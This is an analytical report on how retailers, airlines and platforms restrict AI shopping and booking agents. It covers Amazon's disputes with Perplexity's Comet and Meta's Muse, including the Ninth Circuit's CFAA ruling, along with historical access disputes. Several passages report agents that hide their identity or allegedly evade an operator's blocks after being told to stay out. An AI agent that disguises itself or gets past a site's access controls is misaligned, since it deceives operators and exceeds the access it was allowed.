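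None of these standards requires operators to admit agents, so developers have a reason not to identify theirs. Suppose half of all shops block every agent that identifies itself, and the other half admit all agents. An agent that identifies itself can use only half the shops, while a disguised one can use all of them until somebody detects it. Developers benefit from identifying their agents only if enough operators treat identified agents better than unidentified ones.

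### Partners, own agents and open access

eBay already treats some agents better. It was a launch partner for OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites for people, in early 2025, and its user agreement leaves room for agents with permission, according to MediaPost's *eBay Blocks 3rd-Party Agents, Eyes New Attribution Models*. eBay said in November 2026 that it was talking to other potential partners and looking at how outside agents could help new customers find its goods. It has also been testing a shopping agent of its own, according to EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents*, which expects eBay to be more open than Amazon to outside agents, on eBay's terms.

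Amazon licenses outside AI on the selling side of its business. On 23 September, two days after news of the block on Muse, it announced a plugin that lets sellers use its Seller Assistant inside other AI tools. *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) lists the first two tools as Amazon's own Quick and, as a trial version, Anthropic's Claude. Sellers can therefore get help from Claude with stock and prices through a connection that Amazon designed.

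Amazon's own shopping agent, Buy For Me, has done to other shops much of what Amazon objects to in Muse. The agent, which Amazon began testing in April 2025, shows products from other companies' websites in the Amazon app and buys them for the customer, even if the brand does not sell on Amazon. Morton reports complaints from small businesses that Amazon was using their product data without consent.

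Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on 17 November that the company had not completely ruled out allowing outside shopping agents, provided that they give customers a good experience, according to 新浪网's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026). Amazon would presumably judge whether an agent meets that condition.

Target allows agents to browse in some cases and blocks them in others. Shopify, which provides the software for a very large number of independent online shops, has gone furthest towards open access. According to Apetrei, it has opened a catalogue of 1 billion listings so that shoppers can have agents buy from them. Its position has changed since mid-2025, when the robots.txt file on Shopify shops barred agents from completing a payment without a final review step.

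Shopify earns most of its money from the shops that use it, through subscriptions and fees on payments, so it gains from a sale whether the buyer is a person or an agent. Amazon earns money from sales too, but it also sells advertising to companies that want their products to appear first.

### The reasons operators give

Amazon objected to Muse over security, privacy and transparency. According to TechSpot, Amazon said the agent captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or who had made it. An Amazon spokesman said outside applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

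Meta had said that Muse runs on a secure machine in Meta's cloud and that the AI model never receives the user's password, which is stored separately. That addresses the worry that someone could trick the model into revealing the password. Amazon's complaint still has some merit, because Meta's systems hold the password and Amazon can't check how securely they store it.

A shop could let customers sign in on its own site and give an agent limited access to their account. For example, the agent might be allowed to place orders up to $100 but not to change the address. Many apps already connect to email accounts in a similar way. But only the shop can offer this, so a shop that refuses to work with agents leaves users with the less secure option of handing over a password.

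United gave similar reasons in a statement quoted in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026). The airline said that sharing login details could expose sensitive information and that agents' actions "may result in unintended purchases, account changes, or use of MileagePlus miles". It also said that agents could break federal rules, such as the requirement that passengers confirm in person that their bags contain no banned items.

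The argument about baggage justifies keeping agents out of check-in, but it does little to justify banning an agent from buying a seat weeks earlier. A traveller who approves each step is also unlikely to make an unintended purchase. The concern about login details is stronger because it applies even to an agent that asks before every step. But it doesn't explain why the definition also covers browsers with built-in AI, which may work from the traveller's own computer.

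Critics suspect that United had commercial motives for banning purchases by AI agents. Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst, said the airline did not want another intermediary on top of Google, price-comparison sites and online travel agencies, and also wanted to avoid the cost of flight searches by bots (remarks from a CBS News report, reproduced in Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers*, 2026). The wish to avoid another intermediary fits the rule better, because the rule does not bar searches. The travel writer Schlappig (2026) also questions the airline's motive in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, and warns that the broad wording could affect tools that find seats for miles. That risk seems smaller for tools that only search, although United could still block them from its website.

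Hollister, an industry figure quoted by Aviation Week, argued that hotels gave online travel agencies too much power decades ago in return for quick sales, and warned airlines against giving away "the keys to the kingdom". An AI agent that picks the flight may also decide whether the traveller sees an offer for a better seat.

Amazon has a similar interest in its advertising business, which brought in $68 billion last year, about a tenth of its revenue. An agent told to find the cheapest AA batteries has little reason to consider sponsored listings. If advertisers cut 1% of that spending because agents had taken over the shopping, Amazon would lose about $680 million a year. Amazon denies that this is a threat and says agents do not yet make shopping more convenient, according to Sostav.ru's *Amazon не видит угрозы своему рекламному бизнесу со стороны сторонних ИИ-агентов* (2026).

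The makers of agents reply that shoppers may choose who shops for them, and that an agent has the same permissions as the person who sent it. Perplexity, whose browser can shop for its users, argued this publicly in November 2025 when Amazon told it to stop, and Amazon then sued. The argument is strong for a single ordinary purchase, because the shop receives the same order and money. It is weaker when an agent does things people rarely do, such as reserving ten items for hours on The RealReal.

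The agents an operator admits should indicate its motive. An operator that cares mainly about security would admit any agent that identifies itself and connects safely, while one that cares mainly about income would prefer partners that pay or don't threaten its advertising. Amazon's plugin for sellers fits both motives, because the connection is controlled and the adverts aren't aimed at sellers. Its refusal so far to admit any outside shopping agent fits the income motive slightly better. *Amazon's fight with Meta* (Bishop, 2026) identifies how payments between platforms and agents will work as one of the unsettled questions.

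### When AI companies are the operators

AI companies also restrict what outside software can do with their services. Google sells subscriptions to its Gemini models, which customers can use through Antigravity, its tool for AI agents that write code. Some developers prefer to run the models through other programs. *Google Antigravity and Gemini Neon* (Copes, 2026) explains the rules Google set in December 2026 for what these developers may do.

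Under the terms of 1 December, another program may start and direct Antigravity as long as it leaves Google's software unmodified, so a developer can have one agent assign jobs to several copies of Antigravity. Google still bans programs that take the credential Antigravity receives at sign-in and use it to access the models directly. It also bans passing on raw access to the models, and sharing or pooling accounts.

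The reason is probably the price. Suppose a company charges $100 for a subscription that allows $400 of usage at its pay-as-you-go rates, because most subscribers use far less than the limit. A reseller could buy 50 subscriptions for $5,000, run them at the limit and sell the $20,000 of usage for $10,000. Unlike a gold farmer, who earns gold by playing, the reseller would buy from the operator at a discount, but both need many accounts and sell what the operator meant for one person's use.

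Google announced the new terms days after a developer reported that Google had disabled his whole account, including his email. The post alarmed Antigravity users, but the tool had not caused the lock. The developer had activated a gifted trial on an account he had not used for some time, which set off Google's fraud checks. Google restored the account and called the lock a false positive. It then clarified that users who broke the Antigravity rules would lose access only to Antigravity, not the rest of their Google account, and could appeal.

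This limits the harm of a mistake, as Blizzard's economy holds do. A developer wrongly accused of pooling accounts temporarily loses a coding tool but keeps years of email and photos. United's rules allow it to penalise a customer far more severely because their agent bought one ticket.

Meta, which objected to Amazon's block on Muse, has tried to keep rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. In October 2025 it changed the terms of the interface that businesses use to message customers. From 15 January 2026, AI companies could no longer use it mainly to offer a general-purpose chatbot, although a shop could still use AI to answer its customers. Meta said that chatbots put a heavy load on a system it had built for other purposes. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT, which it said more than 50 million people had used on WhatsApp, and Microsoft withdrew Copilot. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the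 app.

Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms during the investigation, because rivals might otherwise suffer lasting harm before it reached a decision. The European Commission opened its own investigation that month. In February 2026 it told Meta that, in its preliminary view, shutting rivals out of WhatsApp broke EU competition rules, and that it intended to order temporary measures. In March Meta offered to let rival chatbots use WhatsApp in Europe for a year, for a fee.

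A high enough fee for using a platform's official channel can keep rivals out almost as well as a ban. If Meta charged 5 cents for each reply, a rival would pay $30 a month for a user who received 20 replies a day, which is more than many chatbot subscriptions cost. Meta would not have to pay this fee for its own assistant, Meta AI.

Operators can't avoid competition law by rewriting their terms, but it protects agent makers only in some markets. The authorities acted against Meta because WhatsApp is so widely used in Europe that a chatbot maker has few comparable ways to reach the same people. An agent that United blocks can book with another airline on many routes. Amazon would be a more plausible target than United, since it is the largest online retailer in the United States and runs a shopping agent that competes with those it blocks.

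## Can operators enforce their terms against AI agents in court?

Like the publishers that sued bot makers, Amazon has gone to court to stop Perplexity, whose AI agent, the Comet browser, can shop for its users. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking law, won a court order in March 2026 and lost it on appeal in August. The appeal judges left Amazon free to enforce its terms of service as a contract, and Amazon now relies on contract law.

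### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, like Google Chrome, with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The appeal court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), describes how the two work together. If a user asks for a phone charger, the browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, such as which link to open. The browser then requests the next page, and the process repeats. Amazon exchanges data only with the user's computer, and Perplexity's servers receive only what the browser passes on.

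Amazon and Perplexity had clashed before Comet existed. In November 2024 a Perplexity feature called Buy with Pro was placing orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to Retail Insight Network. In a letter recalling this to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, Amazon (2025) complained that customers could have trouble returning goods and said Perplexity had agreed to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies settled on terms.

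Amazon detected the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser in its store in August 2025. Perplexity had chosen not to give the agent a user agent name that would identify it, so Amazon could not easily tell it from a person. Amazon blocked it for a time. Amazon says Perplexity then released new versions to avoid detection, but the companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the user agent name.

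Amazon sent its letter on 31 October and sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on 4 November. Amazon called visits by Perplexity's Comet a trespass that used "code rather than a lockpick", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity replied that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", Customer Experience Dive reported.

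### The user's permission and Amazon's

The CFAA is a criminal law that also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed a "protected" computer, which means almost any machine connected to the internet, that it had done so without authorisation or by exceeding it, and that it had obtained information. Amazon also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, a low threshold that 50 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour would meet.

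On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial, after describing the decision as a close call. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

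The order relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit appeals court. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks together. In a promotion that rewarded users for inviting friends, it caused messages to go out through Facebook. Power carried on after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The court held that an operator can withdraw a company's permission even if users have shared their passwords with that company, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box after the bank has banned them from the building.

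McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service*, called Chesney's order "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents after *Van Buren v. United States*. In that 2021 case, the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a licence-plate database had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to access the database even though he misused it. The decision made it harder to treat a breach of an operator's rules as hacking.

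Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit paused the order on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Comet never had to leave Amazon. Stockopedia reported that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers, and said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

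### Who enters Amazon's computers?

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges decided the case on access alone and did not decide whose permission Perplexity needed.

Judge Milan Smith's opinion began with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, meaning a person or an organisation. The Assistant is neither, so the judges treated it as a tool and asked who was using it to gain access. Under *Van Buren*, access means entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers never connected to Amazon's, so the judges concluded that the user entered Amazon's computers with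 the Assistant's help.

Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle whether Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers, because a company can also break into a computer with a tool. Amazon argued that Perplexity accessed them because Perplexity's servers decided each step. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number without making Apple a visitor to the shop. The comparison is imperfect because Safari does not choose what to buy. The most important fact was that the requests came from the user's computer.

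Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies to civil suits under the CFAA too, because the same words define the crime. If Perplexity broke the CFAA by accessing Amazon, a shopper who sent the Assistant there might be guilty of helping. Smith doubted that Congress had meant to make such users criminals.

Neither side had a precedent that fitted well. Perplexity cited *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision by a federal trial court in California. BrandTotal's browser extension, UpVoice, recorded what Facebook sent to users as they browsed and passed it to BrandTotal. The judge found that the extension did not access Facebook's computers. But UpVoice only recorded pages the user had opened, while the Assistant opens pages itself.

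Amazon relied on *Power Ventures*. The Ninth Circuit replied that the judges in that case had focused on permission and had assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook. Their description also implied that Power had reached Facebook's servers itself. *Power Ventures* therefore still applies to a company whose own computers enter an operator's site after a warning.

The judges found that Amazon's claim under California's computer-access law failed for the same reason. That part of the opinion is less convincing, because the law also covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed, and Perplexity's instructions at least contribute to each visit. Smith acknowledged that the law's definition of access might be broader, but still thought the user was the one accessing Amazon.

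### An agent on its maker's own servers

Meta's assistant, Muse, runs on Meta's cloud computers, so Perplexity's best argument would not be available to Meta.

| Service | Whose computer contacts the operator? | Who chooses the steps? | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | Power's | Power, after users join the promotion | Liable after a warning |
| BrandTotal's UpVoice | The user's | The user | Not liable |
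| Perplexity's Comet | The user's | Perplexity's servers, at the user's request | Probably not liable |
| Meta's Muse | Meta's | Meta's AI model, at the user's request | No ruling |

Amazon would have a stronger hacking claim against Meta than it had against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit decided that choosing the clicks did not amount to access when the user's computer made the requests. Meta both chooses the clicks and makes the requests from its cloud, and it has declined Amazon's request to stay away. Meta could argue that its cloud is only a rented computer. When someone opens Amazon on a machine rented from a hosting company, the user, not the hosting company, has visited Amazon. But a hosting company doesn't choose what to click. Amazon's claim might still fail, because the rule of lenity would help Meta too.

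The law firm Pearl Cohen also reads the ruling as covering agents that run on the user's own device. That reading gives developers a legal reason to run agents there, where operators find them harder to detect. If developers do so, operators will face more agents that they struggle to detect and cannot challenge under the CFAA.

The outcome could also change for Comet itself. The judges said they were applying the law only to the evidence before them, and left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers. The ruling was on an injunction, so Amazon can still try to prove its case at trial.

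### Should ignoring an operator count as hacking?

Amazon's case is strongest on disclosure, because an operator cannot apply its rules to an agent that looks like an ordinary shopper. Both before and after Comet's launch, Amazon had also told Perplexity to stay out. Amazon also said the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option and created security risks. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for news publishers, supported Amazon because its members also depend on controlling access to their websites.

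The appeal judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They called the damage to the shopping experience abstract. Amazon's expert described only one security risk that involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said it had fixed the problems. The judges also thought an injunction would reduce consumers' choice. Amazon has since made a similar complaint about Muse, saying it ignores the personalised recommendations on Amazon's pages.

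EFF argued that the CFAA should cover only people who bypass computer security, and that broader readings have already held back research, competition and security work. It preferred the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a case about copying public web pages, and pointed out that most of Amazon's site is public. That point does not address Chesney's order, which concerned private accounts. The American Civil Liberties Union and Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

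The groups' strongest argument is that Amazon's reading of the law would let an operator make a permitted tool illegal by sending its maker a letter, exposing the tool's users to prosecution. Amazon could answer that Facebook used the same law against Power without pursuing the users who had shared their passwords, but those users would have been relying on the restraint of Facebook and prosecutors, as would the millions of people who now have shopping agents. A civil claim against a company that hides its agent would address Amazon's complaint without putting users at risk of prosecution.

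### Winning on hacking law and losing on contract

The judges said in a footnote that their decision did not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through private terms of service "for its users". They also left open whether Perplexity might be liable for a tort, a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. They did not order Amazon to admit Comet, so Amazon can keep blocking it.

The earlier dispute between hiQ Labs and LinkedIn shows how much a contract can matter. hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. In 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and began blocking it, but hiQ won a preliminary injunction restoring its access. The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2019 and again in 2022, after *Van Buren*. Collecting the profiles was probably not access without authorisation, because anyone could view them without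 a password.

hiQ nevertheless lost the case. In November 2022 the trial judge ruled that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles with automated tools and by using contractors who created fake accounts. The next month hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on collecting LinkedIn data. For most of five years the case had looked like a victory for people who collect public data, but hiQ ended up with neither the data nor the business.

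LinkedIn could rely on its user agreement because hiQ had accepted it as a LinkedIn customer. Amazon's position is less straightforward, because the people who accept its terms are mainly shoppers. It has three ways to use those terms:

- It can suspend the accounts of customers who use Comet, though this means punishing people who spend money in its store.
- It can sue Perplexity for breach if Perplexity accepted the terms itself. The accounts that Perplexity managed in 2024 might help to prove that, but Perplexity could reply that they had nothing to do with Comet.
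- It can argue that Perplexity interfered with its contracts by helping shoppers break them. Amazon's warnings would be good evidence that Perplexity knew about the terms.

Damages in any of these suits would again be limited to proven loss. If 100,000 purchases through Comet each cost Amazon $1 in advertising revenue, the loss would be $100,000. A court order to stop would be worth much more to Amazon than the damages.

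Amazon first tried to save its hacking claim by asking the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the August ruling stayed in place.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can show that Comet worked differently from how the judges understood it, the accusation could also reopen the question of access. By early December the amended complaint was the latest reported step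 in the case.

### Suits over getting past technical barriers

Operators can also sue under Section 1201, the anti-circumvention rule that Blizzard used successfully against bot makers. Amazon's original complaint did not use it, but other operators have invoked it against companies that scrape web pages.

Reddit sued Perplexity and three data-collection companies in New York in October 2025, alleging that they had got past Google's protections to take Reddit posts from search results. Reddit said it had planted a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and that Perplexity's answers included its contents within hours. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, one of the three data-collection companies, in California, alleging that it had evaded SearchGuard, a system that tries to separate people from bots before showing search results.

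The outcome of a section 1201 claim can depend on the court. The Glider case established that in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, an operator does not have to show that getting past a barrier led to copyright infringement. A court in New York does not have to follow that rule. The operator must also have a barrier that controls access. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a section 1201 claim that the publisher Ziff Davis had brought against OpenAI over robots.txt. That file is only a request that automated visitors stay out, so ignoring it does not count as getting past a barrier.

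Amazon would face similar questions if it used section 1201 against Comet. A block that relies on the name a browser reports is weak protection. A system that monitored behaviour and cut off suspected agents would be more like Warden, Blizzard's detection software. Amazon would also have to identify the copyrighted work behind the barrier. Its product photographs might qualify, but most are on public pages that anyone can open.

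Operators might try anyway because the potential damages are large. If a court treated each of the 100,000 orders in the example above as one violation, Perplexity would owe at least $200 per order, or $20 million in total, which is 200 times the contract loss.

### Blizzard and Amazon in the same appeals court

The Ninth Circuit decided both Amazon's case and *MDY v. Blizzard*, which concerned the World of Warcraft bot Glider. In each, an operator tried to use a federal law against a company whose software helped customers break the operator's rules.

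| | *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) | *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's rule | No bots | Agents must identify themselves and stay out of accounts |
| Claim the judges rejected | Using a bot infringes copyright | Perplexity accesses Amazon's computers through its agent |
| Their concern | Companies could turn any conduct they disliked into infringement | Ordinary users could become criminals |
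| Legal options for the operator | Section 1201; interference with contract; breach by players | Terms of service; possible tort claims |

The judges in the Glider case ruled that breaking Blizzard's ban on bots was only a breach of contract, but the judges in Amazon's case did not decide whether ignoring Amazon's refusal would make access unauthorised. An operator can still argue that ignoring its refusal makes access unauthorised if the developer's own computers enter the site, as Power's apparently did.

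Section 1201 and the CFAA also differ in how they treat toolmakers. Section 1201 bars selling a tool for getting past a protection, so MDY was liable even though players ran Glider. The part of the CFAA that Amazon used applies to whoever accesses the computer, so it mattered that the user was the one accessing it. Jagex's CFAA claim against the sellers of iBot ran into the same problem in 2010.

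Interference with contract would apply to toolmakers too, but Amazon would probably have to show that Perplexity acted improperly, a question the Glider ruling left for trial. Hiding an agent after several warnings would count against Perplexity, much as selling extra protection from detection looked bad for MDY. But Comet's users pay the normal price for goods Amazon wants to sell, so Amazon would find it harder than Blizzard to show that helping them was wrong.

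## Do other disputes over automated access predict better?

Gold farming is one of several disputes in which outsiders used a service in ways its operator had forbidden. Four others are old enough to compare. They involved a price-comparison site that copied eBay's auctions, brokers who evaded ticket limits, travel agencies that sold airlines' seats, and apps that logged in to customers' bank accounts. These disputes ended in different ways, and two of them resemble an AI agent buying shoes more closely than gold farming does.

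### eBay and the price-comparison site

Bidder's Edge, a company with 22 employees, let people search more than 100 auction sites at once. It collected the listings with a crawler, a program that visits web pages one after another and copies them. About 69% of the items in its database came from eBay.

eBay gave its permission at first. In April 1999 it let Bidder's Edge crawl the site for 90 days while the two companies negotiated a licence. The court opinion, U.S. District Court, N.D. California's *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc* (2000), says they disagreed mainly over method. eBay wanted the crawler to visit only when a Bidder's Edge user searched for something, which would put less load on its computers. Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings continually, so that its searches ran faster and it could alert users to changes.

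Bidder's Edge stopped when eBay asked, but resumed in November 1999 after finding that rival sites still carried eBay's auctions. eBay offered a licence again, then blocked 169 internet addresses. Bidder's Edge got around the blocks with proxy servers, which made its requests appear to come from other addresses. eBay sued on 10 December, relying on trespass to chattels, the claim Blizzard later made against the gold seller Peons4Hire.

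The Bidder's Edge crawler made about 100,000 requests a day, between 1% and 2% of eBay's total. eBay compared this to sending 100,000 robots a day into a competitor's store to check prices. The judge thought this a poor comparison, because the robots would make up fewer than two in every hundred customers and nobody would see them. In May 2000 he still ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, reasoning that if he allowed one crawler, others would follow, and together they could slow the site or crash it.

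Bidder's Edge closed its search site in February 2001, blaming the market, and settled with eBay a week later. It paid an undisclosed sum and dropped its appeal and its antitrust claims, according to E-Commerce Times. The case had lasted about 15 months. Meanwhile, eBay licensed other companies to crawl its auctions, and in 2002 the Justice Department closed an investigation of the licensing programme without taking action (Cox, 2002, *Feds End eBay Probe*).

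The Supreme Court of California later narrowed the legal theory in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a case about a former Intel engineer who had sent six mass emails criticising the company to thousands of its staff. The court held that using someone else's computer is a trespass only if it impairs the computer or threatens to, and it read the eBay ruling as a case of threatened impairment. Amazon could still bring this kind of claim against Perplexity, but it would need evidence that shopping agents burden its servers, or would if many companies ran them.

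Fischer (2001), a law student or recent graduate writing in a Minnesota law journal, argued in *When Animals Attack* that eBay was really worried about its own users. Fischer predicted that people would soon run personal "desktop agents" to watch auctions for them. If half of eBay's users had a program that checked the site once a minute for three hours a day, eBay would receive 1.7 billion extra requests daily, 17,000 times the load from Bidder's Edge.

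Fischer's best evidence about eBay's motive is eBay's licence with another search site, AuctionRover, which required AuctionRover to show eBay's listings on a separate page under eBay's logo. That condition did not reduce the load on eBay's computers, but it made eBay's prices harder to compare with other sites' prices. Fischer also relied on a claim that eBay had no robots.txt file telling crawlers to keep out, which conflicts with the judge's finding that eBay did warn automated visitors. Twenty-five years later, eBay's new terms named "buy-for-me agents".

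### Ticket brokers and the BOTS Act

Ticket sellers often limit how many tickets one person can buy for a popular concert. Brokers get around the limit and resell the tickets at a profit, so fans pay more or miss out. Neither the seller nor the fans have agreed to this.

The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 prohibits getting past the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or control the order of purchases. National Law Review's *The FTC BOTS Act* explains that it covers public events at venues with more than 200 seats. The Act resembles section 1201, the rule Blizzard used against Glider, except that the barrier need not protect a copyrighted work. The government enforces the Act, so the seller does not have to sue.

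Enforcement was slow. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first three cases in 2021, and the brokers paid $3.7 million in total. Its next action came in August 2025, after President Trump had ordered the agency that March to enforce the Act rigorously. The National Consumers League counted that action as only the second time in nearly a decade that the agency had enforced it.

The FTC's 2025 suit accused Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, of buying at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year. The company allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets for one Taylor Swift concert. The average of 5.6 tickets per account was just under the limit of six, so each account on its own could have belonged to an ordinary fan. Game publishers face the same difficulty in identifying gold farms.

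Key Investment Group replied that it used ordinary web browsers and that the law targeted malicious software, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics*. *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground in April 2026. Under the judge's reading, the Act prohibits evading the limit whether a person or a program does it. An AI agent that buys two tickets for its user normally would seem to comply, but one that jumps the queue might not.

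The penalties are large, but brokers may not pay them in full. Elite Events, a broker that used hundreds of hired buyers, many of them abroad, agreed in July 2026 to a penalty of more than $10.7 million. It will pay $300,000, about 3% of that, because it cannot afford the rest, according to the FTC.

In October 2026 the government sued a much bigger broker, REPS & Co. According to Giacomazzo's *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (2026), the complaint alleges that REPS has spent more than $1.3 billion on 18.5 million tickets since 2022 and made at least $120.8 million from high-demand shows. The profit from the Beyoncé concert was about $640 per account. A $40 rise in the price of a new account, which more than halved the profit in the earlier example of a gold farm, would barely affect such a broker. WSOC-TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged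 resale ticket schemes* (2026) puts the maximum fine at about $53,000 each time a broker exceeds a limit. Fines that large would deter brokers who expected to be caught and could pay, but if the allegations are true, REPS built its business while the Act was in force.

Operators may also profit from the people they are supposed to exclude. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, alleging that the companies tacitly worked with brokers and then earned money again when the brokers resold the tickets on Ticketmaster's marketplace. A year later a judge ruled that the company must face the suit (Houghton 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). Game publishers had a milder conflict of interest, since gold farmers paid for subscriptions.

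Ticketmaster also lets some prices rise with demand, which takes profit from brokers much as official tokens take customers from gold sellers. Greene (2026) objects that fans still have to pay an inflated price or stay at home, as they did with scalping.

### Airlines and online travel agencies

Online travel agencies use software to search airlines' websites and book seats for their customers. The passenger wants the booking and pays for it, but the airline may not want the agency involved. Ryanair, which prefers to sell directly, has long accused agencies of adding hidden charges and giving it false contact details for passengers.

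Ryanair sent Booking.com letters telling it to stop scraping Ryanair's site, then sued it in Delaware in September 2020 under the CFAA, the US anti-hacking law. A jury unanimously found for Ryanair in July 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Ryanair Wins Verdict in Scraping Case Against Booking.com*, 2024). The verdict made Booking.com responsible for a partner company that had entered myRyanair, the password-protected part of the site, according to Ryanair's own lawyers, Donoghue and Fuga (2024), in *District Court Ruling Offers Insight into Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*.

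The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved that Booking.com caused it at least $5,000 in losses, as the CFAA requires (Irish Legal News, *Judge overturns Ryanair's US court win against Booking.com*). *Court Overturns a Bad Jury Verdict Against Scraping* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, attributes the original verdict to a confusing jury instruction and calls it very doubtful that US law should govern a dispute between an Irish airline and a Dutch website. The case then went to a federal appeals court, where the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warned in July 2025 that the trial court's reading of the CFAA would harm data journalists.

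Contract law has served airlines better. In a dispute between Ryanair and the Dutch comparison site PR Aviation, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that a website owner may restrict the use of its data by contract even if neither copyright nor the EU's database right protects that data. In 2021 a federal court in Texas ordered the agency Kiwi.com to stop selling Southwest Airlines tickets because Kiwi.com was probably breaking Southwest's terms. LinkedIn also won on contract against hiQ after losing early rulings on the CFAA.

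From January 2024, Ryanair signed agreements that let several agencies, including Kiwi.com and loveholidays, sell its flights if they showed its real prices. These licences have settled more of the dispute than courts have, but Ryanair chose which agencies got them, and in December 2025 Italy's competition authority fined it about €256 million for obstructing travel agencies. Ryanair said it would appeal.

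### Apps that logged in to bank accounts

Since about 1999, companies have offered to show customers all their bank accounts in one place. Customers gave these companies their bank passwords, and the companies' software logged in and copied the balances, a method called screen scraping. The customers had agreed to this, but the banks usually had not. Budgeting apps, lenders and payment services later relied on the same method.

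Banks objected that customers were giving away their passwords and that the software burdened their systems. In late 2015 JPMorgan Chase and other large US banks reportedly interrupted some of the software's connections, which stopped apps such as Mint from updating. In January 2017 JPMorgan agreed with Mint's owner, Intuit, that customers would approve access on the bank's site and that the data would travel through an interface the bank controlled, so Intuit would no longer need their passwords.

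A German dispute over the payment service Sofort is closer to AI shopping. Customers of online shops entered their bank login and a one-time code on Sofort's page, and Sofort made the transfer. The banks' standard terms barred customers from entering them on outside sites, while banks backed a rival payment service, Giropay. In 2016 Germany's competition authority found that the rule unlawfully restricted competition and that security did not justify it. Amazon likewise objects to an outside service that holds its customers' passwords, and Amazon runs a competing service of its own.

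The EU settled the dispute over access to bank accounts by statute. Its second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015 and applied from January 2018, lets licensed companies read accounts and start payments with the customer's consent, and banks cannot insist on a contract first. The licence matters as much as the access because it puts the companies under a regulator's supervision and requires them to carry insurance or a similar guarantee.

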